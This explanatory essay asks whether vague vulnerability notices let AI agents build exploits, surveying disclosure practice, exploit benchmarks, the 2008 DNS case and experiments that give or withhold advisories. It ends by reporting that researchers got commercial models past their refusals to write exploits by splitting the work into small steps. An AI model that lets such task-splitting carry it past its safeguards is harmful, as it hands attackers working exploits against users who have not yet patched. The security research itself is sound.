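# Whether a vague vulnerability description is enough for AI agents to build a working exploit

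## What a vulnerability description can contain, and what a working exploit is

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another person's files or running commands on a server. Whoever finds one normally tells the developers first and the public later, so that a fix exists by the time attackers hear of it. This practice relies on the assumption that a short public notice without technical details should leave an attacker with days or weeks of work. AI agents, which are language models that can search code and run programs by themselves, have put that assumption in doubt.

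In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor and a core maintainer of the OCaml programming language's compiler, wrote that the mere rumour of a security flaw now seems enough for attackers to find an exploit (reported in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison, 2026). His own agents had found the exploit from a rough idea of what the flaw was about, according to a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*.

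The strength of this claim depends on what "rumour" and "exploit" mean. A rumour might be a date for a security update or a paragraph that names the broken feature. People use "exploit" both for an input that crashes a program and for an attack that takes over a machine.

### From private report to installed fix

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides the handling of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. At discovery, only the finder knows about the flaw, unless an attacker has found it independently. The finder then reports it privately to the developers and sometimes to a coordinator. The developers check the report, reproduce the problem and write a fix. The PHP Foundation, which supports the web programming language PHP, advises maintainers in its guide to do all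 this in a private copy of the code. A public change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" discloses the flaw even if the developers reveal nothing else.

While developers prepare a fix, the people who know about the flaw agree to keep it secret for a set period, called the embargo. The OCaml security team usually sets 90 days. According to the timeline reproduced in Willison (2026), the security research team Wiz Research reported flaws in PHP on 24 August 2026, and the fixed versions came out on 21 October. During an embargo, users run the vulnerable program without knowing about the flaw. A hint that leaks in this period, the one that worries Madhavapeddy, reaches attackers before anyone can install a fix.

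On release day, the PHP Foundation wants developers to merge the fix into the public code, release the new version, and then publish the advisory, which describes the flaw, its effect, the affected versions and the remedy. Once the fix is merged, anyone who watches the code can read it. Attackers can also compare the new version with the old to work out what was wrong, which is called patch diffing, so the foundation allows minutes or hours between release and advisory and warns against days. Vendors have often taken longer. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that in 242 cases, 78 per cent of the sample, the vendor fixed the flaw first and disclosed it about 17 days later on average, though a few slow vendors can raise such an average. During the gap, someone who compared the versions could know more about the flaw than users did.

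The CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, often comes later still. Someone has to reserve an identifier, fill in the record and publish it. The CVE Program requires only the identifier, the affected products, a description and a reference. The code-hosting site GitHub assigns many of these identifiers. According to Willison, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says the wait is now three to four weeks, up from two or three days before the recent surge in AI-found flaws. An agent given a CVE description in an experiment is therefore often in the position of an attacker who could also have read the fix.

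The last stage is installing the fix. For cohttp, the OCaml web library behind Madhavapeddy's claim, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* listed the packages in every release it showed as vulnerable after the library's developers had published a fixed version. At this stage, attackers can know everything about the vulnerability while many machines still run the old code.

### Six levels of detail

Suppose Larkspur, an invented program for publishing photo albums on the web, has a path traversal flaw. Larkspur should serve pictures from one folder only, but it builds the file path partly from what the visitor's browser sends, so a visitor can craft a request to read files elsewhere on the server. Path traversal is a CWE class, one of the standard categories security researchers use to sort flaws. The developers could announce the flaw at any of six levels, from least to most revealing.

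| Level | What Larkspur's developers might publish | What a reader still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Existence notice | "A security release of Larkspur is coming on Tuesday." | The kind of flaw, the feature, the versions and the effect |
| Product-and-class hint | "Larkspur has a path traversal flaw." | Which feature, which versions, and whether an attacker needs an account |
| Advisory | "In versions 3.0 to 3.4, visitors without an account can read files outside the album folder through the download page. Upgrade to 3.5." | The faulty code, the correction and the input that sets off the flaw |
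| Code location | The advisory, plus the file and function that build the download path | What the function gets wrong, and which input turns the mistake to use |
| Patch | The lines of code before and after the fix | An input that the old code accepts and the new code refuses |
| Trigger | One request that makes version 3.4 return a harmless test file from outside the folder | Which files on a real server are worth reading, and how to get past its other defences |

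Even the existence notice names the product, and if the product is open source, the reader already has access to all of its source code. The PHP Foundation accepts such notices because they help users plan a quick update, as long as they give the date of the security release and don't mention the component, the symptom or the versions.

Real documents can span more than one level. The CVE record for cohttp, OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026), has a one-sentence description with the library, the fixed version and the kind of flaw, which is barely more than a product-and-class hint. The OCaml advisory for the same flaw has the faulty function in its title. The PHP Foundation's model of a good advisory title is "SQL injection in report export via sort parameter", which includes both the feature and the input field.

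The levels are also ordered by how much detail they contain, not by when the information becomes public. An open-source project makes its patch public when it merges it, before the advisory appears. An attacker who has only the advisory therefore either hasn't looked at the repository or is targeting a closed-source program.

The "descriptions" researchers give agents can also be more detailed than the word suggests. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the *CyberGym* test from 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. They had a language model rephrase the developers' notes on each fix, and excluded cases whose notes did not reveal roughly where the flaw lay and what caused it. In the main test, an agent gets the source code and a text somewhere between an advisory and a code location. Higher levels add a trace of the crash, and then the patch. Success with such a text is weak evidence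 that an agent could work from a rumour, if a rumour means a notice less detailed than an advisory, with no code location, fix or triggering input, though exactly where to draw that line needs a separate argument.

### Naming a flaw, triggering it, exploiting it

An agent that starts from one of these notices may only identify the flaw, such as Larkspur's download page failing to check the path. It may also trigger the flaw with an input that makes the program misbehave. Such an input, or a program that delivers it, is a proof of concept (PoC). A working exploit goes further by achieving an attacker's goal, such as reading secret data or running commands, on a realistic target. Published success rates can refer to any of these outcomes, which differ greatly.

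Naming a bug doesn't require running the program, so the program's behaviour cannot confirm the answer, and a grader has to compare it with the known cause. Triggering a bug can be tested mechanically. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues run each candidate input on the program from before and after the fix, and count a success only if the old version crashes and the new one does not. They build both versions with sanitizers, extra checks that halt the program at the first illegal use of memory. Such a crash shows that an attacker can reach the bug, but not that they could do any harm with it, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post from the AI company Anthropic.

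*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where that test stops. It gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw and asks it to run code with privileges it should not have. The target holds a freshly generated secret, the flag, which the agent can read only if it succeeds. For the ordinary application programs in the set, the researchers had to rebuild every target without sanitizers, which make a PoC easy to verify but halt the program at the first memory error, before an exploit can make use of it. In May 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, produced working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws (17 per cent) within two hours each. It had the triggering input in every case, and both the target's standard defences and the model's own safeguards were switched off.

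The steps in between account for the drop. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers and tests nine models on 41 past flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent has to reach the faulty code and trigger the bug. It must then turn random memory corruption into reads and writes it controls, escape the sandbox that V8 puts around a web page's data, and redirect the program to its own code. Modern systems also place code and data at random addresses, so an exploit must find them while it runs. All nine models reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were fairly close in the number of flaws they triggered, 27 and 37, but GPT-5.5 ran its own code on none of them in the main test, while Mythos Preview did so on 18.

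Those scores are already out of date. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, reports scores of 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. OpenAI worried that the model might already have been exposed to the older flaws, so it also tested the model on V8-style tasks from the preceding three months, where it scored 39.0 per cent.

 The newer flaws may also simply be harder, and the two figures cannot separate that from familiarity.

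Nearly all of this evidence concerns memory errors in languages such as C and C++, where turning a crash into a takeover requires the most work. The flaw in Larkspur requires little further work, because a request that returns one file from outside the album folder needs only a small change to return a more valuable one. A low exploit rate on browser bugs is therefore weak evidence that a path traversal flaw in a web program would be hard to exploit.

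An agent can also succeed by a route other than the flaw described. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in ExploitGym, but 69 of them did not count because the agent had not used the flaw it was given. A test of whether a description led to an exploit therefore has to check that the exploit uses the flaw described.

### What the agent knows and what it can do

In the zero-day setting, testers give the agent a program but no information about the flaw, as at CyberGym's lowest level. In the one-day setting, they also give it information about a flaw that is already public. The amount varies widely, so a one-day score is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was given. In *CyberGym*, Wang and colleagues use "one-day" for the level that includes the patch. Lee and Brumley also supply the patch, along with an identifier and a short description. By default,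 *ExploitGym* provides a description and a triggering input but no patch. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses ten CyberGym tasks and provides only the source code and the description, on the grounds that a developer with a bug report has only these.

The no-hint baseline is the success rate of the same agent on the same target without the description. Only the difference between the agent's success rates with and without the description measures what the description contributed. If an agent finds a flaw unaided in most runs, a high one-day score reflects the agent's ability more than the description's usefulness.

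An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the code or running a terminal command, software carries the action out, and the model sees the result before it chooses again. A plain chatbot can read a notice, suggest what might be wrong and draft an exploit, but it can't test the draft. Lee and Brumley give their agent the full source code, builds of V8 from before and after the fix, a debugger, a command line and 300 turns. The agent may submit drafts as often as it likes, and learns each time which of the 16 capabilities the draft demonstrated. CyberGym's agents see the program's output and exit code after each attempt and use them to revise the input.

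A real attacker has access to much of this equipment. Anyone can download an open-source program, build the vulnerable version and test exploits on it in private. Closed source is still an obstacle, but a shrinking one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks at the first attempt on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's core logic from the compiled file alone. However, an attacker may get only one try on a live system, while a grader allows repeated attempts. This is why Cheng and colleagues emphasise whether an exploit works reliably as well as whether it works at all.

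## Why a hint shortens the search for a flaw

An agent that starts with only a program's source code has to choose what to read, and in a large program most of what it reads has no flaws. A hint can save effort by showing that there is a flaw to find, narrowing the code the agent has to search, and identifying the kind of mistake to look for. It can also help the agent decide which suspicious piece of code to pursue and when to stop looking.

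Most hints do several of these things at once. The invented advisory for Larkspur points to the download page, implies a path traversal flaw, and describes an effect that the agent can compare with each candidate flaw it finds.

### What a smaller search saves

Suppose the program Larkspur has 2,000 functions and one of them contains the flaw. All the figures here are invented. An agent checks one function at a time, at $0.50 each, so one pass through the program costs $1,000. When the agent checks the flawed function, it has a 40 per cent chance of recognising the flaw. The chance of missing it in five independent passes is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so five passes cost $5,000 and find the flaw about 92 per cent of the time.

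If the developers mention the download page, and only 50 functions involve downloads, five passes over those functions cost $125 and succeed just as often. The hint provides log₂(2,000/50), or about 5.3 bits of information, where each bit halves the code left to search. Naming the exact function would provide about 11 bits. The vague hint contains less than half the information of an exact location, yet it removes 97.5 per cent of the cost. This is a good theoretical reason to expect a vague description could help an attacker almost as much as a precise one.

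Naming the class of flaw still leaves all 2,000 functions to search, but it makes the mistake easier to recognise. If it raised the recognition rate to 70 per cent, two passes would be enough.

| What the agent knows | Functions to check | Recognition rate | Passes | Cost | Chance of finding the flaw, if it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 40% | 5 | $5,000 | 92% |
| A security release is coming | 2,000 | 40% | 5 | $5,000 | 92% |
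| The class of flaw | 2,000 | 70% | 2 | $2,000 | 91% |
| The feature that contains the flaw | 50 | 40% | 5 | $125 | 92% |

The first two rows are the same because an existence notice doesn't narrow the search, but only raises its expected return. Suppose an exploit would earn an attacker $20,000, but the attacker sees only a 10 per cent chance that Larkspur has such a flaw. Five passes would then earn about $1,800 on average and cost $5,000. If a notice confirmed the flaw, the same passes would earn about $18,400 on average. The notice also gives the attacker reason to search for longer. After five fruitless passes, an attacker without the notice should put the chance of a flaw below 1 per cent and give up, while one who has seen it knows the flaw is still there and has reason to try a sixth pass or a better model.

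### Where the example is too simple

The 92 per cent figure assumes that the passes are independent. If a model always recognises some flaws and never recognises others, further passes add nothing. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover flaws that AI systems had already found, suggests that this happens. Even with added context, all ten models missed 11 of the flaws, and all ten found 21 others. The models also found a smaller share of the flaws in larger programs, as one would expect if the amount of code matters.

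The example also puts the whole flaw in one function and assumes that a class name helps equally with every kind of mistake. *Antares* (2026), a study of models built to locate flaws, found that classes with localised signatures are easier to find within a fixed budget of terminal commands, while flaws spread across a program stayed difficult for every family of models. An agent looking for SQL injection can search for the places where a program builds database queries, but "a logic error" gives it no similar pattern. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), agents receive the type of weakness but no advisory text, file name or fix, and they still have difficulty finding the right code in a whole repository.

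The figure of 5.3 bits holds only if an agent without a hint would search everywhere equally. A sensible agent starts with code that handles input from outside, which includes the download page, so it already has some of the information in the hint. If the hint is wrong, or the agent misreads it, the $125 is wasted.

False alarms would widen the gap again. If the agent wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound functions, five passes would produce about 500 false alarms over the whole program and about 12 over the download functions. Testing each alarm at $10 would double the cost of either search.

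The last omission matters most here because the example ends when the agent recognises the flaw, before it writes the exploit. Writing the exploit costs the same however the agent found the flaw. If it cost $2,000, the total would be $7,000 without the hint and $2,125 with it. A hint that made the search 40 times cheaper would make the whole exploit only about three times cheaper.

The run that finds a flaw can cost far less than the whole search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most critical flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The other runs also produced several dozen findings, so $20,000 is not the cost of finding that flaw alone.

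### Narrowing in practice

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan measured how narrowing the search affects a model's success rate in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Heelan had already found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model the relevant code in a single prompt, with no tools, and told it to look for this class of flaw. o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given about 3,300 lines of code, roughly the minimum needed to understand the problem. With about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in 1 of 100 runs.

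If the size of the extract made no difference, a gap this wide would still arise by chance about 3 or 4 times in 100, and the test covers only one flaw. But the result suggests that the invented example underestimates how much narrowing the search helps. The small extract was about 27,000 tokens long (tokens are the units of text a model reads). With it, o3 read about 340,000 tokens per success, compared with about 10 million with the large extract. Cutting the code to between a quarter and a third of its length reduced the tokens read per success to about a thirtieth, because the model also recognised the flaw more often. That ratio rests on a single success with the large extract, so it could easily be far off.

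Heelan's runs also show why an agent needs help choosing among candidates. On the smaller extract, 66 runs found no bug, 28 reports were false alarms and 8 were successes. These add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. On the larger extract, the hint about the class led to a different, unannounced use-after-free that Heelan hadn't known about, in the code that handles logging off. Heelan estimated about one useful report for every 50 useless ones.

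Newer and much smaller models can recognise a flaw when someone else has narrowed the search to the faulty code. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026) reports a test with a flaw that Mythos Preview had found and exploited in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort isolated the faulty function, explained its role and asked eight models to assess it. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system that narrows the search in this way, so it has an interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

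After a reader objected, Fort showed six of the models the corrected function three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the original test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find it in a haystack. The commenter is right about unaided discovery, but an attacker with a good hint has much less code to search and can rule out false alarms by running the program. A corrected function is also an unusually hard case because it looks so much like the faulty one, so false alarms are probably less common on ordinary code.

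*From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Google Project Zero, 2024), written when models were much weaker, recommended using a flaw that developers have already fixed as a hint for finding similar ones, a method called variant analysis. The team argued that a known bug removes "a lot of ambiguity" from the search because it gives the agent a concrete theory that a similar mistake exists elsewhere. They gave their agent, Big Sleep, recent changes to the database program SQLite, with the developers' notes on each, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. Big Sleep found a serious memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed the day they received the report. The team then tried fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs, but did not find the error in 150 hours of processor time.

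This was an early success for the method but weak evidence for the reasoning behind it, because the error was only loosely related to the change the agent started from, and the team doesn't report a comparison run without the changes. The transcript does show how an agent can do without a precise hint. Big Sleep was vague about what it was trying to trigger until the program crashed. It explained the error accurately only after the crash, which showed it which candidate to keep.

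In a 2025 case, the hint was closer to a rumour. Google's threat analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not identify it. According to The Hacker News (2025), they passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, and Google credited the combination of this intelligence and its AI agent, Big Sleep, with finding the flaw in SQLite before the attackers could use it. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), names a Google analyst as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Because a person and an agent worked from private clues, the case is weak evidence of what an agent could do with a public notice.

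### Success with a hint, minus success without it

The agent's success rate without a hint depends heavily on its budget. With $125, the agent in the Larkspur example could check only 250 of the 2,000 functions, once each, and would find the flaw 5 per cent of the time. The hint about the download page raises that to 92 per cent, a gain of 87 percentage points. With $5,000, the agent succeeds 92 per cent of the time without the hint and almost always with it, so the hint adds only 8 points.

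A better model has much the same effect as a bigger budget. As agents improve, they will build more exploits after rumours, but more of those attempts would have succeeded without the rumour. To tell how much the rough idea helped Madhavapeddy's agents, someone would have to run agents on the same code without it.

Models have become better at finding flaws without a hint. LWN's *A flood of useful security reports* (2026) recounts that models in 2024 needed a lot of structure and guidance even on small test problems, but by February 2026 Anthropic was reporting real flaws in major open-source programs, found with far less of either. Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, with no hint about any flaw. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity levels and took full control of the program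 in ten cases. Two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached the third level only once.

These figures count any flaw the model found. The baseline for measuring what a rumour about one particular flaw contributed has to be the chance of finding that flaw without the rumour, which is lower. The difference may not matter to an attacker who only wants a way in.

Hints should matter most for flaws that agents rarely find alone, and the results of *HoF-Bench* fit this. Added context cut the number of flaws that every model missed from 16 to 11, while the number that every model found hardly changed (22 without context, 21 with it). Withholding descriptions of the flaws that every model found without context would have protected nobody. Some experiments withhold a public advisory to measure how often agents find the flaw without it, and these are better evidence of a hint's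 effect than any single success.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

People could work out a flaw from a vague announcement long before they had AI agents. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. It allowed cache poisoning, in which an attacker gets a name server to store a false address and so sends its users to the wrong machine. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes a secret meeting in March at which DNS experts and vendors agreed on a fix that would hide exactly what the flaw was. The vendors released it together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for 30 days and promised to explain the flaw in full at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August.

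This announcement contained more than a rumour would, though people remember it as having no details. On the first day, US-CERT's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) named the type of attack, the servers at risk and the remedy, which was to make attackers guess an additional random number. CERT/CC's note of the same title (2008), in the version last revised in 2014, lists three known weaknesses and explains that new research had combined them to great effect. In a mailing-list post the day after the alert, Bellovin (2008) pointed out that Paul Vixie had already described the basic attack in 1995. The remedy revealed less about the flaw than most patches do, because researchers had recommended it against cache poisoning for years, as Edge (2008) explains in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*.

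*Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (Claburn, 2008) reports that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. His discovery became public only in August. In *Black Ops 2008*, the slides for a later talk, Kaminsky (2008) called the idea that a bug can't be reverse engineered "officially discredited" and added, "I tried".

Halvar Flake published the first well-known public guess on 21 July, 13 days after the announcement. In *DNS Speculation*, Flake (2008) wrote that he had done almost no work on network protocols and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS. He disagreed with the request for silence, arguing that if an average person with some security background would need N days to work out the flaw, a clever criminal with money at stake might need a quarter of that. Without public guesses, he argued, nobody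 would know whether N was four days or several months, and users would have only a feeling of safety.

Flake expected his guess to be wrong, but Kaminsky reportedly called it "close" (Wilson, *Kaminsky to Give More Info on Super-Secret DNS Flaw*). In a mailing-list post from the same day, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (2008), natron judged it incomplete and mostly a repeat of known problems. Matasano, a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed in confidence, supplied the missing part in a full explanation that it published and quickly withdrew. MIT Technology Review reports that within days the Metasploit project, which writes sample attacks for security testing, had released two that used the flaw. A real attack on AT&T's servers followed. On 25 July, just over half of the name servers that users tested on Kaminsky's website were still vulnerable, down from 85 per cent at the start.

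The episode shows that an expert could use a notice that named a flaw's class, the affected servers and the remedy to find the flaw in about two days. It is weaker evidence about exploits, because the public exploits appeared only after Matasano's leak. No one knows how many people tried and failed, either.

Edge notes that the flaw had gone unnoticed for around 25 years, which gives a rough baseline. The narrower search may not account for the whole drop from 25 years to 51 hours, because the notice also put the flaw in the *New York Times* and gave many experts a reason to look for it at the same time. Before AI, much of the protection in a vague notice came from the shortage of such experts, few of whom would have spent two days on a rumour about an obscure library.

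## Experiments that give or withhold a public advisory

Researchers can measure how much a public description helps an AI agent by running the same test with and without it. They could not do this for the DNS announcement of summer 2008, because events could not be rerun without the announcement. An early test, in April 2024, found a very large difference. Later tests found smaller ones, largely because the flaws were harder, the rules for success were looser or the agents were better at working unaided.

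### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. Most were in web applications, and a few were in Python packages or software that runs containers. The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable system in a sandbox. Their agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 with 91 lines of code around it, and had access to a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search. It got five tries at each flaw, and the researchers checked by hand whether any try had worked.

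The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 per cent) when given the CVE description, but only one (7 per cent) without it. A single attempt with the description succeeded 40 per cent of the time, which put the cost of a successful exploit at about $8.80. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none of the flaws even with the description. The agent was not simply remembering the flaws, because it exploited nine of the 11 that became public after GPT-4's training data ended.

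Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But without the description it still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, and it exploited only one of those five. If the description had only helped the agent identify the flaw, the agent should have done about as well once it had identified the flaw itself, succeeding in about 40 per cent of tries. If it identified each of the five flaws in only one of its five tries, that rate would give about two exploits, and getting only one could easily be bad luck. If it identified them in every try, the rate would give four or more, and getting only one would mean that the description also helped with writing the exploit. The paper doesn't report how often the agent identified each flaw.

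The way the agent worked also contributed to its low score without the description. It would list several kinds of attack, choose one, and keep trying variations of it when it should have moved on to another. The researchers suspected that an agent with better planning would do better, which would also have raised the score without the description.

### Did the agent look up the answer?

Ten days later, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) argued that the agent had probably used much more than the description. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, all linked from the flaws' entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue. Most were only a few lines long. An agent with web search could have used the description mainly to find one of these exploits, then adapted it. Rohlf also objected that the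 sample was very small, and that the researchers had probably favoured simple flaws by choosing ones they could easily reproduce.

Rohlf then gave GPT-4 only a CVE description. It failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include. This was one informal attempt, and Rohlf had no direct evidence that the original agent had copied anything. Nobody outside the team could check whether it had, because Fang and colleagues had released neither their code nor the model's outputs, and had withheld their prompts from the public at OpenAI's request.

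The objection matters a great deal for rumours because there is usually no public exploit to look up during an embargo. An agent that depends on one would succeed with a leaked hint much less often than 87 per cent of the time.

The same group's next study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 on 14 web flaws published after its training data ended, and made sure that the agents didn't search for the flaws online. The agents worked as a team, in which a planner explored the website, a manager handed out tasks, and specialists each tried one kind of attack. Without descriptions, the team exploited 42 per cent of the flaws (about 6) within five tries. The single agent from the earlier study exploited about half as many without descriptions (roughly 3) and about 1.8 times as many with them (roughly 11). Using a team therefore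 closed more than a third of the gap between the single agent's results with and without descriptions, with no change of model.

The team may have had hints. According to *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a rival system, the prompts included the official CVE description. Zhu and colleagues write only that they adapted the prompts to each flaw to supply necessary information, such as a user account. In the run they describe in detail, the planner gave its specialists generic instructions, as one would expect if it had no description. But they didn't publish the prompts, so the 42 per cent figure is less certain than it looks.

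### CVE-Bench

Daniel Kang, who worked on both studies, later questioned whether such small, hand-picked sets of flaws were representative. The group tried to do better with *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which drew on critical flaws added to the NVD between 1 May and 14 June 2024, all in free, open-source web applications. They kept the 40 flaws they could reproduce, each of which took them 5 to 24 hours of work.

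Each application runs in its own sandbox. The agent has to achieve any one of eight goals:

- make the website stop responding
- read files on the server
- create a file on the server
- change the database
- read a secret table in the database
- log in as the administrator
- give an ordinary user higher privileges
- make the server contact a forbidden address

A grading program checks for all of these goals. A real attacker might have them too, so a success comes close to a working exploit. In the zero-day setting, the agent gets the web address, the list of goals and, where needed, basic instructions for using the application. In the one-day setting, it also gets the NVD's description of the vulnerability.

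The researchers tested three agent designs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, including an improved version of the team from the previous study. The abstract gives the best result as 13 per cent, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the agents had the description. The introduction reports 13 per cent with it, while the results section reports 13 per cent without it and 25 per cent with it. In a talk in May 2025, Kang (2025) gave about 15 per cent with the description and 10 per cent without. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that collects scores on the benchmark, lists 12.5 per cent with the description and 10 per cent without when agents had five tries, a difference of five flaws to four. These figures fit the abstract best. For single tries, it lists 7 per cent with the description and 8 per cent without, so the description made no clear difference.

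Even the widest of these gaps, 12 points, is far smaller than the 80 points Fang and colleagues found. The main reason is that GPT-4o failed on most of the flaws even when it had the description. An agent that exploits only 12.5 per cent of flaws with a description can't have gained more than 12.5 points from it. These flaws were probably harder than those in the 2024 studies. Zhu and colleagues also found many NVD descriptions so brief that the agents still had to explore the application to understand the flaw.

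The scoring rules narrowed the gap further. An agent succeeded if it reached any of the goals, even without using the flaw in the NVD entry. AutoGPT, one of the designs, did better over five tries without the description than with it, because it found easier flaws than the official ones. On a payroll system, for example, it broke in through the login form, although the NVD entry was about a different page. The zero-day rate in CVE-Bench therefore overstates how often agents exploit the described flaw without seeing the description.

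The grading program also had faults. According to *CyberEvolver*, a later audit found that the program could credit a database attack that had never run. The audit estimated that this fault could have raised the best one-day score from about 12.5 to 57.5 per cent. The benchmark's developers corrected the fault in version 2.0. Other audits of claimed exploits have found similar problems.

By 2026, the zero-day setting had become much easier for the best models. *CyberEvolver* cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, which reports a score of 90 per cent in the zero-day setting without the source code. It lists no one-day score, but a description could have added at most 10 points. The test covered only 34 of the 40 flaws, and it used the original version of the benchmark, so some of the successes may have been grading errors. All the flaws had also been public since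 mid-2024, so the model may have read about them in training. If it remembered the advisories, leaving them out of the prompt didn't really withhold them.

### AgentXploit-Bench

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids counting exploits of the wrong flaw. Its benchmark contains 72 known flaws from 12 open-source projects, most of them tools for building or running AI agents, including AutoGPT. In the researchers' own system, an analyser reads the source code and lists possible routes from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. An exploiter then tries these routes on a running copy of the program. An attack counts as a success only if a separate checker confirms that it had the expected effect and the analyser had reported a matching route for that flaw. The system found eight further flaws during the tests, which the researchers left out of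 the score.

In the end-to-end mode, the system gets the source code and the running program but no information about the flaw. In the exploit-only mode, the exploiter gets the true description of the flaw. Averaged over three runs, the system exploited 59.3 per cent of the flaws end to end and 88.0 per cent with the description.

The researchers also tested the analyser alone, and it found 71.8 per cent of the flaws. If the system exploited 88 per cent of the flaws it found, it would succeed on about 63 per cent overall, which is close to the actual 59.3 per cent. The description therefore seems to have helped mainly by removing the need to search for the flaw. One run supports this, since the analyser had never reported the right flaw in 20 of the 29 failures.

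Liang and colleagues ran OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, on the same tasks with the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex. Codex succeeded on 38.4 per cent end to end, or 46.3 per cent when its token limit matched their own system's usage. They didn't test Codex with the descriptions, but the comparison with their system shows that the success rate without descriptions can vary by 13 points or more with the software around the model, even at a similar budget.

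Codex also often gave up early. In 92 of 216 runs it declared itself finished without a working exploit, and in 88 of those it still had tokens left. When the researchers quadrupled its token limit and told it to continue until it succeeded or ran out, its success rate rose from 38.4 to 45.8 per cent. This fits the idea that an existence notice helps by giving an attacker reason to persist, but the researchers changed the token limit and the instruction together, so the extra tokens may account for most of the gain.

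The model may also have seen some of these flaws in training. To test this, the researchers took 20 of them, renamed the functions and variables, removed the comments and moved the files. The analyser's success rate fell only from 71.7 to 68.3 per cent, so it wasn't relying much on familiar names. A larger concern is that 22 of the 72 flaws come from a single project. On the other 50, the system's end-to-end success rate in one run was 48 per cent.

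The four comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Flaws | With description | Without | Gap in points | Tries per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4, single agent | 15 | 87% | 7% | 80 | Best of 5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, single agent | 14 | about 76% | about 21% | about 55 | Best of 5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, best of three designs | 40 | 12.5% | 10% | 2.5 | Best of 5 |
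| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5.1-Codex, two-part system | 72 | 88.0% | 59.3% | 29 | 1, averaged over three runs |

A small gap between the success rates with and without the description is reassuring only if both rates are low, as they were for GPT-4o in CVE-Bench. For GPT-5.3-Codex on the same benchmark, the gap would be small because the success rate is high even without the description.

### Exploits in bulk from published records

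Two projects from 2025 tried to produce exploits in large numbers, starting from CVE records. Weiss and Khayet described one in *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, an August 2025 post on the valmarelox blog. Their system took 10 to 15 minutes and about $1 per exploit. Commercial models at first refused to write exploits, but stopped refusing once the researchers divided the work into a long series of small steps.

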